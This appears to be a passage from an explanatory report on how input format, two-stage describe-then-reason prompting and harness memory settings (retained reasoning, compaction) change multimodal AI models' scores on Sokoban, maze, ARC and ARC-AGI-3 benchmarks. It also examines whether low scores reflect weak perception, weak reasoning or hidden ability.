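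In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2025) replaced the picture of a Sokoban board with a list of objects and their coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score rose from 1.0 to 6.0 and o4-mini's from 1.3 to 5.3, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at zero. They conclude that structured input can "unlock planning capabilities" that raw images do not bring out. That is plausible for the two models that improved, although the list also spared them from having to locate the objects. Text alone was not enough for the other three, but their scores don't show how poorly they read the images.

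### Training only the model's vision

Zhang and colleagues then tested their diagnosis by trying to fix the fault. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 questions about reading boards, such as what a cell contains, where it is, or how to write out the whole board as text. None of the questions involved moves, rules or plans. Training changed the vision encoder, which processes the picture, and the projector, which passes the result to the language model, but left the language model unchanged.

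| Test, from pictures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | 23.3% | 90.8% |
| Single-step prediction | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| State tracking | 43.1% | 67.9% |
| Sokoban, single-turn | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| Sokoban, interactive | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| Maze, single-turn | 13.8% | 67.1% |

The repair experiment is stronger evidence than a gap between picture and text scores. Switching to text also favours the models' tendency to search in words, but in the repair experiment the pictures, prompts and language model stayed the same. The model must therefore have solved the additional levels by combining better vision with planning ability it already had. The mazes are especially convincing because none appeared in the training data.

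The maze result also confirms that a text grid can hide planning ability. After training, the model solved 67.1% of mazes from pictures but only 52.0% from text. It could now locate 95.4% of marked cells in pictures, compared with 78.3% in text grids, so the text format had probably been limiting its performance.

Two control experiments make other explanations less likely. One trained the same parts of the model on the same amount of data, using solutions to Sokoban levels. Localization fell to 2.9% and maze success to 11.1%, so extra training on Sokoban pictures was not enough by itself. The other trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on the board-reading questions in text form. The trained model reached 100% localization from text but only 20.8% from pictures, so learning the question format cannot explain most of the gain.

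The diagnosis also predicted which models better vision would not help. Training on the original picture questions raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's localization from 11.2% to 100%, but its single-step accuracy from pictures stayed at 20.7% and it still solved almost no levels. This training differed slightly from the earlier treatment, because it changed the language model and projector but not the vision encoder. A test on another model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, also fitted the prediction. Its localization rose from 16.7% to 92.1%, while its success in interactive Sokoban barely changed, from 0.9% to 1.8%. But this model solved only 3.1% of levels even from text, so there was little room for improvement.

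Retraining part of a model can bring quick gains, but it is a bigger change than altering the interface. Printing row and column numbers raised interactive Sokoban success almost as much, to 18.7%, and is cleaner evidence of hidden ability because it leaves the model unchanged.

### Larger models and less tidy pictures

Better vision did not make the Qwen model good at Sokoban. About 155 of its 225 interactive attempts ended in a deadlock both before and after training. The improvement in vision was also narrow. Success rose from 10.7% to 64.0% on mazes from another generator when they were drawn in the familiar style, but fell from 49.3% to 17.5% on mazes drawn by different software. The model's score on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, also fell from 73.2% to 56.0%.

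The repair experiments covered only small open models. Outsiders cannot retrain just the vision encoder of GPT-6.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the claim that planning limits those models rests only on their test scores.

Simple grids also leave out much of what makes real scenes hard to interpret. In *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability*, Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues (2026) tested models on stacks of blocks in which some blocks hid others. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 3% of the time on a set of problems chosen because it found them hard. Success rose to 84% when the model only described what it saw in each view, and other software combined the descriptions and made the plan. The model had evidently seen most of what the plan required, but this is not evidence of hidden planning ability, because the software did the planning.

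*Knowing Is Not Seeing* comes closer to providing such evidence, using 28 levels of a physical puzzle game designed for people. The best model without a text description of the game's state solved nine levels, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 when given a description. People passed 61% of the levels on average. An evaluator who relied on the picture version would therefore have judged the models to be well below human level, even though at least one of them could do better than most people.

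## Abstract puzzles split into a seeing stage and a reasoning stage

In a maze or a game of Sokoban, the model knows the rules and has to find the moves. In puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, it has to find the rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how each input becomes its output, and applies the same rule to a new input. There are no moves to plan, so these puzzles test reasoning in a broader sense. (A later version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games.)

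One example in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the pair below. The letters stand for green, blue and yellow cells, and the numbers are the usual codes for those colours.

```
          Input                         Output
. . . . .   [0,0,0,0,0]       G . . . .   [3,0,0,0,0]
G G . . .   [3,3,0,0,0]       . G G . .   [0,3,3,0,0]
. . G . .   [0,0,3,0,0]       . . . . .   [0,0,0,0,0]
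. . . B B   [0,0,0,1,1]       . . . . .   [0,0,0,0,0]
. . . Y B   [0,0,0,4,1]       . . . . .   [0,0,0,0,0]
```

The position of the yellow cell in its 2×2 block determines how far the green shape turns. In this pair, the yellow cell is at the bottom left and the shape makes a half-turn. In the test input, the yellow cell is at the top left, so the solver needs the puzzle's other pairs to learn how far to turn the shape.

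People see the coloured picture. Models usually get the numbers on a single line, one row after another, so cells that touch vertically are five numbers apart in a grid five cells wide, and 30 apart in the largest ARC grids. Most people would find the puzzle much harder in that form. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that people do better than models on ARC mainly because the format suits human vision, not because they reason better.

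### Describing each picture before solving the puzzle

To test this, they had models solve puzzles in two ways. In the one-stage test, the model received all the pictures and answered. In the two-stage test, it first described each picture in a separate request, then solved the puzzle using the descriptions and the pictures together. They used three sets of puzzles:

- Mini-ARC has ARC-style puzzles on 5×5 grids.
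- Bongard-LOGO shows two sets of drawings, one of which shares a hidden property, and asks which set a new drawing belongs to.
- ACRE shows which groups of objects make a board light up, and asks whether a new group would do so or whether the evidence leaves it open.

The weak model was GPT-4o on Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO, and the older LLaVA-1.5 on ACRE. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

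| Who describes and who reasons | Mini-ARC | Bongard-LOGO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, one stage | 8.1 | 62.0 | 22.0 |
| Weak model describes, then reasons | 20.1 | 73.0 | 34.5 |
| Strong model describes, weak model reasons | 31.5 (o1), 32.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 80.0 (o1) | 82.5 (GPT-4o) |
| Strong model, one stage | 52.0 (o1), 34.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 78.0 (o1) | 93.0 (GPT-4o) |

Describing the pictures first raised the weak models' scores by 11 to 13 points. The descriptions alone provided most of the gain, since GPT-4o got 70% on Bongard-LOGO from descriptions without any pictures. However, the Bongard-LOGO scores are consistent with a sample of 100 problems, which is small enough that chance could produce much of an 11-point difference. On ACRE, guessing among three answers would score about 33% if each question counts separately, so LLaVA-1.5's 34.5% may be no better than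 chance.

The most convincing result comes from ACRE, where LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 34.5% to 82.5% when GPT-4o described the pictures. LLaVA-1.5 could therefore work out which objects lit the board once it had an accurate description of them, an ability hidden by its low score from the pictures.

The Mini-ARC results are less clear. GPT-4o with o1's descriptions scored 20 points below o1 alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 had seen these puzzles in training, because it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on them but does worse than Sonnet on ARC-AGI. But o1 may simply have reasoned better, since it reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't. Wang and colleagues didn't test a weak describer with a strong reasoner, which would have helped settle this.

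### Whether reasoning leaks into the descriptions

The model describes each picture without seeing the others, so it cannot compare them, and the rule must come from the reasoning stage. If it described an input and its output together, it might write that the green shape had made a half-turn, which would be most or all of the solution.

This guards against the most obvious kind of leak, but the describer still gets help from its prompt. The Mini-ARC prompt contains instructions to describe the shapes and locations of objects and any patterns. It also specifies that 0 is background and that the notes should help other models "discover transformation rules". Grouping three cells into one object, and treating that object as more important than the cells, is already part of solving an ARC puzzle. The one-stage model had to do this without instructions to look for objects.

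Wang and colleagues regard such hints as ordinary human perception and attribute the whole gain to better perception. That claim is too strong, because their two-stage test also gave the model several more requests and more room to write than the one-stage test did. GPT-5.5's maze results showed that extra room to write can greatly raise a score by itself.

The describer also makes mistakes. In a sample description of the input grid above, it puts the top two green cells one row too high. It gives the yellow cell's position as (3,4), which is correct only if the column comes first, but the rest of the description puts the row first. Anyone who read the row first here too would put the yellow cell in the wrong corner and probably infer the wrong rotation.

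The sample refers to cells by value, such as "value 3", so the describer apparently received the Mini-ARC grids as numbers, perhaps along with the pictures. If so, some of the perception errors on Mini-ARC were errors in reading lists of numbers.

### Where the failures began

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and assigned each failure to one of four steps: seeing the example pairs, finding the rule, seeing the test input, or applying the rule. If several steps went wrong, they counted only the earliest.

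In the one-stage tests, 103 of 120 failures (86%) began with a perception error. Adding the same models' two-stage failures lowers the share to 76%. The paper's summary figure is about 80%.

Counting only the earliest error makes perception look more important than it is. A model that misreads an example never gets a fair chance to find the rule, so nobody learns whether it would have found it. The two-stage results show how often it would not:

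| Failures on the same sample of puzzles | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Began with perception | 103 | 62 |
| Began with reasoning | 17 | 34 |
| Total | 120 | 96 |

Descriptions removed 41 perception errors, but the models solved only 24 more puzzles, because reasoning errors doubled. So the 86% is closer to an upper limit on what better perception could fix.

The categories are also hard to apply. In one example of a perception error, the model writes that the green cells stayed in place when they had moved. It may have misread the output, or it may have chosen a rule too early and described the grid to match. As with mazes, the written reasoning isn't enough to tell which happened.

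### Leading ARC scores come from text

Wang and colleagues' results apply to models that work from pictures. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all ARC evaluations give models the grids as numbers. Poor vision therefore cannot explain most published ARC scores, although a model may still misread a list of numbers.

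The human advantage is also smaller than people often assume. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that individual people average 76% on the original ARC and 60% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The often-quoted human score of 100% means only that at least one person solved each puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper.

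Beger and colleagues tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside". The models scored far lower when given pictures instead of text. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% from text and 5.6% from pictures, while people solved 73% from pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved more than 60% from text and about 5% from pictures.

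The models also had to state each rule in words, which separates finding the rule from drawing the answer. With pictures and the ability to run code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, much as the Claude models did with mazes. Grid accuracy on pictures therefore understated the models' ability to find rules.

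When models received the puzzles as lists of numbers, their scores overstated their reasoning ability. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on something the puzzle's designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, Gemini sorted shapes by the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours. Number lists can therefore raise a score by adding clues that the picture doesn't contain.

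Pictures may even be slightly better for finding a rule. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), Zhang, Zang and colleagues had models state a rule from either pictures or text, then apply it in text. Rules found from pictures led to scores 3 to 3.5 points higher in all three models. But when the models used pictures instead of text to apply a rule, scores fell by 7 to 21 points because the models confused neighbouring cells. The small gain from pictures could be due to chance, but the loss is too large for that. *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) compared nine ways of presenting ARC grids and similarly found that text gives precise positions, pictures show shapes, and combining the two works better.

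### When reasoning costs more than seeing

Perfect perception is not always enough to solve an abstract puzzle. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) showed models one animal that was an example of a new concept and several that were not. The models had to work out whether the concept depended on the animal's shape, texture or pattern, and then classify new pictures.

Each model then attempted the puzzles in three more ways: given its own list of every picture's attributes, the correct list, or the rule itself. The difference in score between the two lists measures how much poor perception lowers performance, and the difference between the correct list and the rule measures the effect of poor reasoning. Guessing would score 50%.

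| Model | Own list | Correct list | Rule given | Cost of perception | Cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.4% | 77.7% | 100% | 6 points | 22 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.9% | 84.9% | 100% | 13 points | 15 points |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 68.1% | 95.9% | 100% | 28 points | 4 points |

Ogata and colleagues measured how much performance 16 models with downloadable weights lost at each stage. Twelve lost more in reasoning, and the four InternVL models with at least 8 billion parameters lost more in perception. The team also tested the stronger GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, but did not separate the two losses for them.

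They also raised GPT-6.1 Terra's score from 71.4% to 88.6% by telling it that the concept depended on one of three kinds of attribute, without describing any picture. Asking Qwen3-VL-32B to propose possible rules, eliminate some and apply the rest in three separate requests raised its score from 55.1% to 69.3%. The descriptions in Wang and colleagues' two-stage method also came with extra requests and hints about what mattered, so similar effects could account for part of the method's gain.

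Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that Wang and colleagues left out, in *Perception or Reasoning?*. For every question a model got wrong, they tried a stronger describer with the original reasoner, and then the original describer with a stronger reasoner. They did this for four models on 17 benchmarks. On the MME benchmark, better reasoning corrected more wrong answers for two Qwen models, while better descriptions corrected far more for Gemma 3 27B. Scores on the same test can therefore be limited by vision in one model and by reasoning in another. The method is somewhat biased towards identifying perception as the bottleneck, though, because each wrong answer had four chances to be corrected with better descriptions and only two with better reasoning.

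Models also struggle with ARC-style puzzles presented as text, with no image to misread. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced a program that generates such puzzles and tested models on 1,600 of them, each with ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of inputs correctly, but every model solved all ten inputs for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen scored 83.3% on puzzles about the centre of a grid and 33.3% on counting. Some of these failures may come from the difficulty of finding shapes in a list of numbers.

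### Models that read correctly but reason worse

A model can also fail between seeing and reasoning. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) rendered written maths problems as images of black text on a white background. It tested each model on the original text, on the image, and on the model's own transcription of the image.

| Model | Original text | Image | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
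| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 39.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 70.9% | 76.4% |

The scores recovered completely, so the transcriptions must have contained what the models needed. The models could read the problem but solved it less well when working directly from the image. Lau and colleagues call this a reasoning-access gap. Newer models have it too. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% from text and 77.8% from images.

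They also report that when Qwen3-VL-8B answered a problem incorrectly from an image, its transcription was correct 92% of the time. This is weak evidence, because nearly all its transcriptions were correct and it also got about a quarter of the problems wrong when given them as text.

Lau and colleagues ran a better test by changing the model's internal processing. They trained a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B to solve problems from images, then transferred the copy's internal representations of the images into the original model. The original model's score rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, almost matching its score when given the problems as text. Its reasoning had not changed, so its own representations of the images must have been harder for it to use than the copy's.

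This offers another explanation for Wang and colleagues' results. When GPT-4o described the pictures for itself, it used the same visual system as before, so it could not have described a shape it was unable to see. Its gain suggests that it already had at least some of the information, and that writing it down made it easier to use. But typed text is an unusually favourable case, because a transcription preserves everything that matters, and few scenes are as easy to put into words.

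### What descriptions leave out

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that for some visual tasks, putting the image into words destroys the information the task needs. They extend this argument to the earlier step in which the vision encoder and projector convert the image into a representation the language model can use. Training rewards preserving what people usually mention, such as a cat on a table, but not exact geometry. If two images that need different answers end up with the same representation, later reasoning cannot tell them apart.

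That last step is sound, but their experiments don't show that the loss is unavoidable. They tested 15 models from 2025 and earlier on hidden words, distorted characters, colour-blindness charts and merged Chinese characters, and nearly all scored zero. Worked examples in the prompt barely helped. But training the vision encoder of a small Qwen model, with the projector and language model unchanged, raised its score on hidden words from 0% to 86.7%. The same architecture could evidently pass on the information once the encoder captured it, although the improvement did not carry over to images in other styles.

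The argument is weak for ARC itself. Gao and colleagues rate ARC-AGI-2 as easy to put into words, and a list of numbers records every cell exactly, though it is inconvenient to read. Ordinary descriptions also often lose little information. When Yang and colleagues had models answer from their own descriptions, written without knowing the question, average scores fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points. The loss could be much larger in tasks that depend on exact angles or on which object hides another, and a two-stage test could make a capable model look worse on those tasks.

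### How to interpret a two-stage gain

If the same model describes and reasons, a gain proves that it could solve more puzzles than the one-stage test showed. That is hidden ability, whatever the cause, because anyone with access to the model can ask for descriptions first. Attributing the gain to perception requires ruling out the alternatives:

| Other possible cause of the gain | How an evaluator could check |
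|---|---|
| More requests and more room to write | Give the one-stage test the same allowance |
| Hints about what to look for | Put the same hints in the one-stage prompt |
| Easier reasoning from words than from images | Check whether the model answers factual questions about the images correctly |
| Descriptions that contain part of the solution | Have a program write them from the true grid, cell by cell |

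If a weak model scores higher when a stronger model describes the puzzle for it, the gain shows that the weak model can reason from good information, as LLaVA-1.5 did on ACRE. But the score measures the two models together, and an evaluator should count it if users could realistically combine them.

If splitting the task into two stages doesn't improve a model's score, that is weaker evidence than an improvement would be. A model that misreads a picture may misdescribe it in the same way, so it would fail with two stages as well, even if it could have solved the puzzle from an accurate description.

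## ARC-AGI-3 games played under different memory settings

A model that forgets its conclusions can look like a poor planner even if it reads every input correctly. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) released it in March 2026 as the successor to the static ARC puzzles. OpenAI and ARC Prize have each run the same model on the same games with different memory settings, and the scores differed by as much as 80 points.

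The benchmark has 135 games, each with at least six levels, according to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished, semi-private games and reserves another 55 for a competition.

Players see a board of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours, and they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until they act. They get no instructions, so they have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning before they can plan. In the game ar25, for example, moving a blue shape three cells left moves an orange shape three cells right. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked out this mirror rule by the fifth frame and finished the level in 24 actions. Opus 4.7 took 136 actions and never stated the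 rule.

The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level. The test stops an agent at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so an agent that matched people on the first of six levels and failed the rest would score about 5% for the game.

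At launch, every model scored below 1%, so the differences between scores mean little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, GPT-5.4 at 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25% and Grok 4.20 at 0%. The April edition of the technical report lists Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok at 0.10%.

ARC Prize (2026) announced the games with the line "Humans score 100%", which means only that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would get about 48% on the public games under the benchmark's own scoring.

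### The models read text, not pictures

The harness returns each frame as text, so the model doesn't have to interpret images, but it may still have trouble finding shapes among 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that this is the main bottleneck. In a single trial on the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions on the number grid without finishing. With a picture of the board, it needed 12 to 24 actions, compared with a human baseline of about 10.

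For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers wrote five games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The result could also be evidence about memory, since a short string takes up far less of a model's context than a full board. The imitations were also inexact because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

The games compared below differed in what the model kept in memory, but the model received the board as a number grid in all of them, so the grid cannot explain the differences in results. The grid may well still hold some models back.

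### ARC Prize blames the models

In May 2026 ARC Prize staff went through 160 replays to find out why GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18% on the semi-private games. As ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains, they wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. Three kinds of failure kept recurring:

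- The models noticed what an action did but made no use of it. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by the sixth step that one key turned a container and another poured or dipped paint. It never concluded that it should aim the container and then dip it to reproduce the target.
- They mistook the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout.
- They won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus held on to a version of its click theory and never recovered.

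ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 settled too confidently on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but did not commit to it. On this account, the models were bad at working out how the game works, and the harness contributed little to the problem.

GPT-5.5's reasoning, however, came from a separate run from the one that produced its score. It returned no reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode", prompting it to describe more explicitly how it interpreted the game.

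On 1 June ARC Prize reported that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, had answered the original prompt with only an action and no reasoning. In that prompt, ARC Prize had told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but had not invited them to write notes there. ARC Prize changed the prompt to say explicitly that they could carry context forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because retesting would have cost an estimated $40,000. GPT-5.5 was almost certainly one of the six, so its 0.43% score probably comes from a game played without notes.

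### What the harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July. The score puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. When they looked at its attempts, they found that the harness was removing two kinds of memory.

Suppose on turn 30 the model works out, in its private reasoning, that one key rotates a shape and the shape has to match a target. It replies with an action and perhaps a brief note. The harness carries out the action and sends a new request with the past boards, moves and visible replies, but without the private reasoning. On turn 31 the model has to work out the rules again, with nothing left of its earlier reasoning except any note it wrote.

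The harness also limits the record of past turns to 175,000 characters. Beyond that, it deletes the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation. Most of the record consists of boards, and about 42 fit at one character per cell, so after 200 turns the record no longer includes the start of the game.

OpenAI replaced both settings. With retained reasoning, the next request includes the private reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts turn 31 with its conclusion about the shape and the target. With compaction, when the conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older part. The summary drops the old boards but can keep what the model learned from them.

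On the 25 public games, the two changes together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. It completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level.

The additional 25 points are hidden ability. Nobody retrained the model, and the summaries contain only what it had learned by playing.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored a few days earlier. But OpenAI used the public games, while Opus 5's score is from the semi-private ones, which seem to be harder. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and about 1.5%. The technical report also describes the public games as deliberately easier. ARC Prize's testing policy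 now states the opposite, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

In September ARC Prize ran its own comparison on the semi-private games. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

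| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

At the same effort level, scores in the two columns differ by 36 to 80 points. The scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each column and come from different effort levels.

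Reasoning effort had little effect on the score with the adapter but a large effect with the standard harness, probably because the model then had to think hard on every turn to work out the game again. An evaluator who tested at low effort to save money would have recorded 17.5% with the standard harness, though the same model could score 98.0% at low effort with the adapter.

Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort under the standard harness. Perhaps, without private reasoning, it did more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference may also be partly due to chance. The "none" setting should produce little private reasoning to retain, so most of the 61.5-point gain there presumably came from how the adapter handles long conversations.

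At maximum effort, the test cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $17,000 with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended on both the harness and the model, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right. Astra needed its memory to get from 62.7% to nearly 100%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had the same two kinds of memory in July and reached only 38.3%, on games that seem to be easier.

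### Whether the standard harness stayed the same

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July and Astra's 62.7% in September can be compared fairly only if the standard harness was the same both times. In both months, the model lost its private reasoning after each action and had to rely on visible notes. In July, OpenAI described a record that loses its oldest entries at 175,000 characters. In September, ARC Prize described notes that the model can carry through the whole game, and didn't mention a limit.

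Both descriptions could fit the same harness. A model that copies its notes into each new reply never loses them, because truncation removes the oldest messages first. But if ARC Prize had added a separate notepad that survives truncation, Astra would have had better memory than GPT-5.6 Sol, and part of the 55-point rise would be due to the harness. ARC Prize announced no such change in its September post, so the two harnesses are probably the same or nearly the same. The code is public, so readers can compare the versions.

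The prompt changed in June, so the March and May scores are less comparable with the later ones, at least for GPT and Gemini models.

### A shared harness or the maker's own settings

ARC Prize's main argument for the standard harness is that every model plays under the same conditions. The harness provides all the information a player needs, and the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage with that. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet argued at launch that ordinary people can play these games without special help, so a general intelligence should be able to. The notes are also visible, while the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

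OpenAI argues that it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in its products. A test that switches them off measures the model in a condition few users will encounter. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's argument, since the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

A shared harness can also favor some models over others. Every model got the same original prompt, but it led GPT and Gemini models to play without notes while other models wrote them. The Decoder reports a similar dispute in July over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older API that lacked features Claude's API already offered.

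Chollet conceded much of OpenAI's point in his reply. According to The Decoder, he accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, but rejects harnesses built to solve the benchmark. He sees "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The standard harness is useful for comparing how well models manage with plain notes. A safety evaluator usually wants to know what a user could get the model to do, and any paying customer can turn on retained reasoning and compaction. So it would be unsafe to argue that a model lacks an ability based on the standard harness alone.

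ARC Prize now says it will report both conditions and label them. Its overview page, *Results*, still gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. By November it listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score required the provider adapter. The same list has Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, at 2.82%, and without a label readers can't tell whether it played badly or had little memory available.

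### Harnesses that add tools or knowledge of the games

Several other near-perfect scores come from harnesses that do more than preserve memory. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the semi-private games (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) but 99.95% in a test on the 25 public games (Strands Agents, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*). The Strands harness saved every board to a file and let the model search that file and run its own programs. The model wrote 734 programs. The gap of almost 70 points therefore combines the effects of better memory, code tools and a different set of games.

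ARC Prize tested Astra with a similar harness, PRO-LONG. In one maze-like game, the model wrote separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols, so programs did some of the planning. ARC Prize reports such results separately because its human testers had no code interpreter. The results are still relevant to safety evaluations, since an attacker would give the model a computer.

Knowledge of the particular games can also raise scores. In Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a Gemini Flash model scored 37.33% when it started from scratch and 96.42% when it received notes that a stronger model had made on the same games. As an extreme example, ARC Prize built a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Neither the 96.42% nor the 100% measures how a system would handle a game that nobody had studied for it. Researchers outside ARC Prize often can't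 test this, because the unpublished games are not available for general academic use (*Schema*, 2026).

The technical report uses one such harness as evidence against all harnesses built for the benchmark. Researchers at Duke University built it around a few public games, and it let the model run Python code to retrieve and process its history. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game TR87, but in another game, BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, and that neither reading the boards nor the interface format limits the models.

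The numbers don't support the first conclusion very well. The Decoder's launch article describes TR87 as a game the builders knew, but the technical report lists only three games that they worked on (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and TR87 isn't one of them. If that list is right, the harness helped enormously on one unseen game and not at all on another, so it did transfer, but unreliably. The second conclusion doesn't fully follow either, because a model that can run code can use it to help read the board.

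Results on the competition's hidden games are mixed as well. Banwait built a harness that describes the objects on the board and lets a small open model write code. It scored about 59% to 63% on the public games in single passes, but 16.53 on the hidden ones. Part of the drop may be due to the competition's limit of nine hours on one graphics processor for all the hidden games. But purpose-built systems can do much better on unseen games. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%. ARC Prize reports that the company's prize-winning entry at an earlier stage was a small open model that played by writing and running Python.

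### How much of the May diagnosis survives

In May, ARC Prize read replays from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. OpenAI's July experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the September comparison used GPT-6 Astra. If a memory problem hid ability in the later models, that doesn't prove the older ones had the same ability. Banwait's comparison table does credit GPT-5.5 with 99.99% using a provider adapter, but Strands Agents gives that figure for Astra, so the table probably names the wrong model.

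The diagnosis of GPT-5.5 now looks doubtful. ARC Prize saw the model name the right idea and then keep returning to other theories, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move would behave in much the same way. Lost memory could also explain the failure to carry lessons from one level to the next, and GPT-5.6 Sol got past the first level of at least one such game when it could remember. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol remained far from a perfect score even with full memory, so the older GPT-5.5 probably had real weaknesses too.

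The diagnosis of Opus 4.7 is better supported. Claude models did write their thoughts in their replies, so Opus had notes to rely on. Its theory about clicking in ka59 was wrong, but it carried that theory from one level into the next, so it had remembered it. Its first level there took only 37 actions, few enough to fit in the record if the limit was the same as in July.

Truncation may have hurt Opus in longer games. In ar25, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror line, then gradually began to follow rules it had made up. By that point, the first boards would have been truncated.

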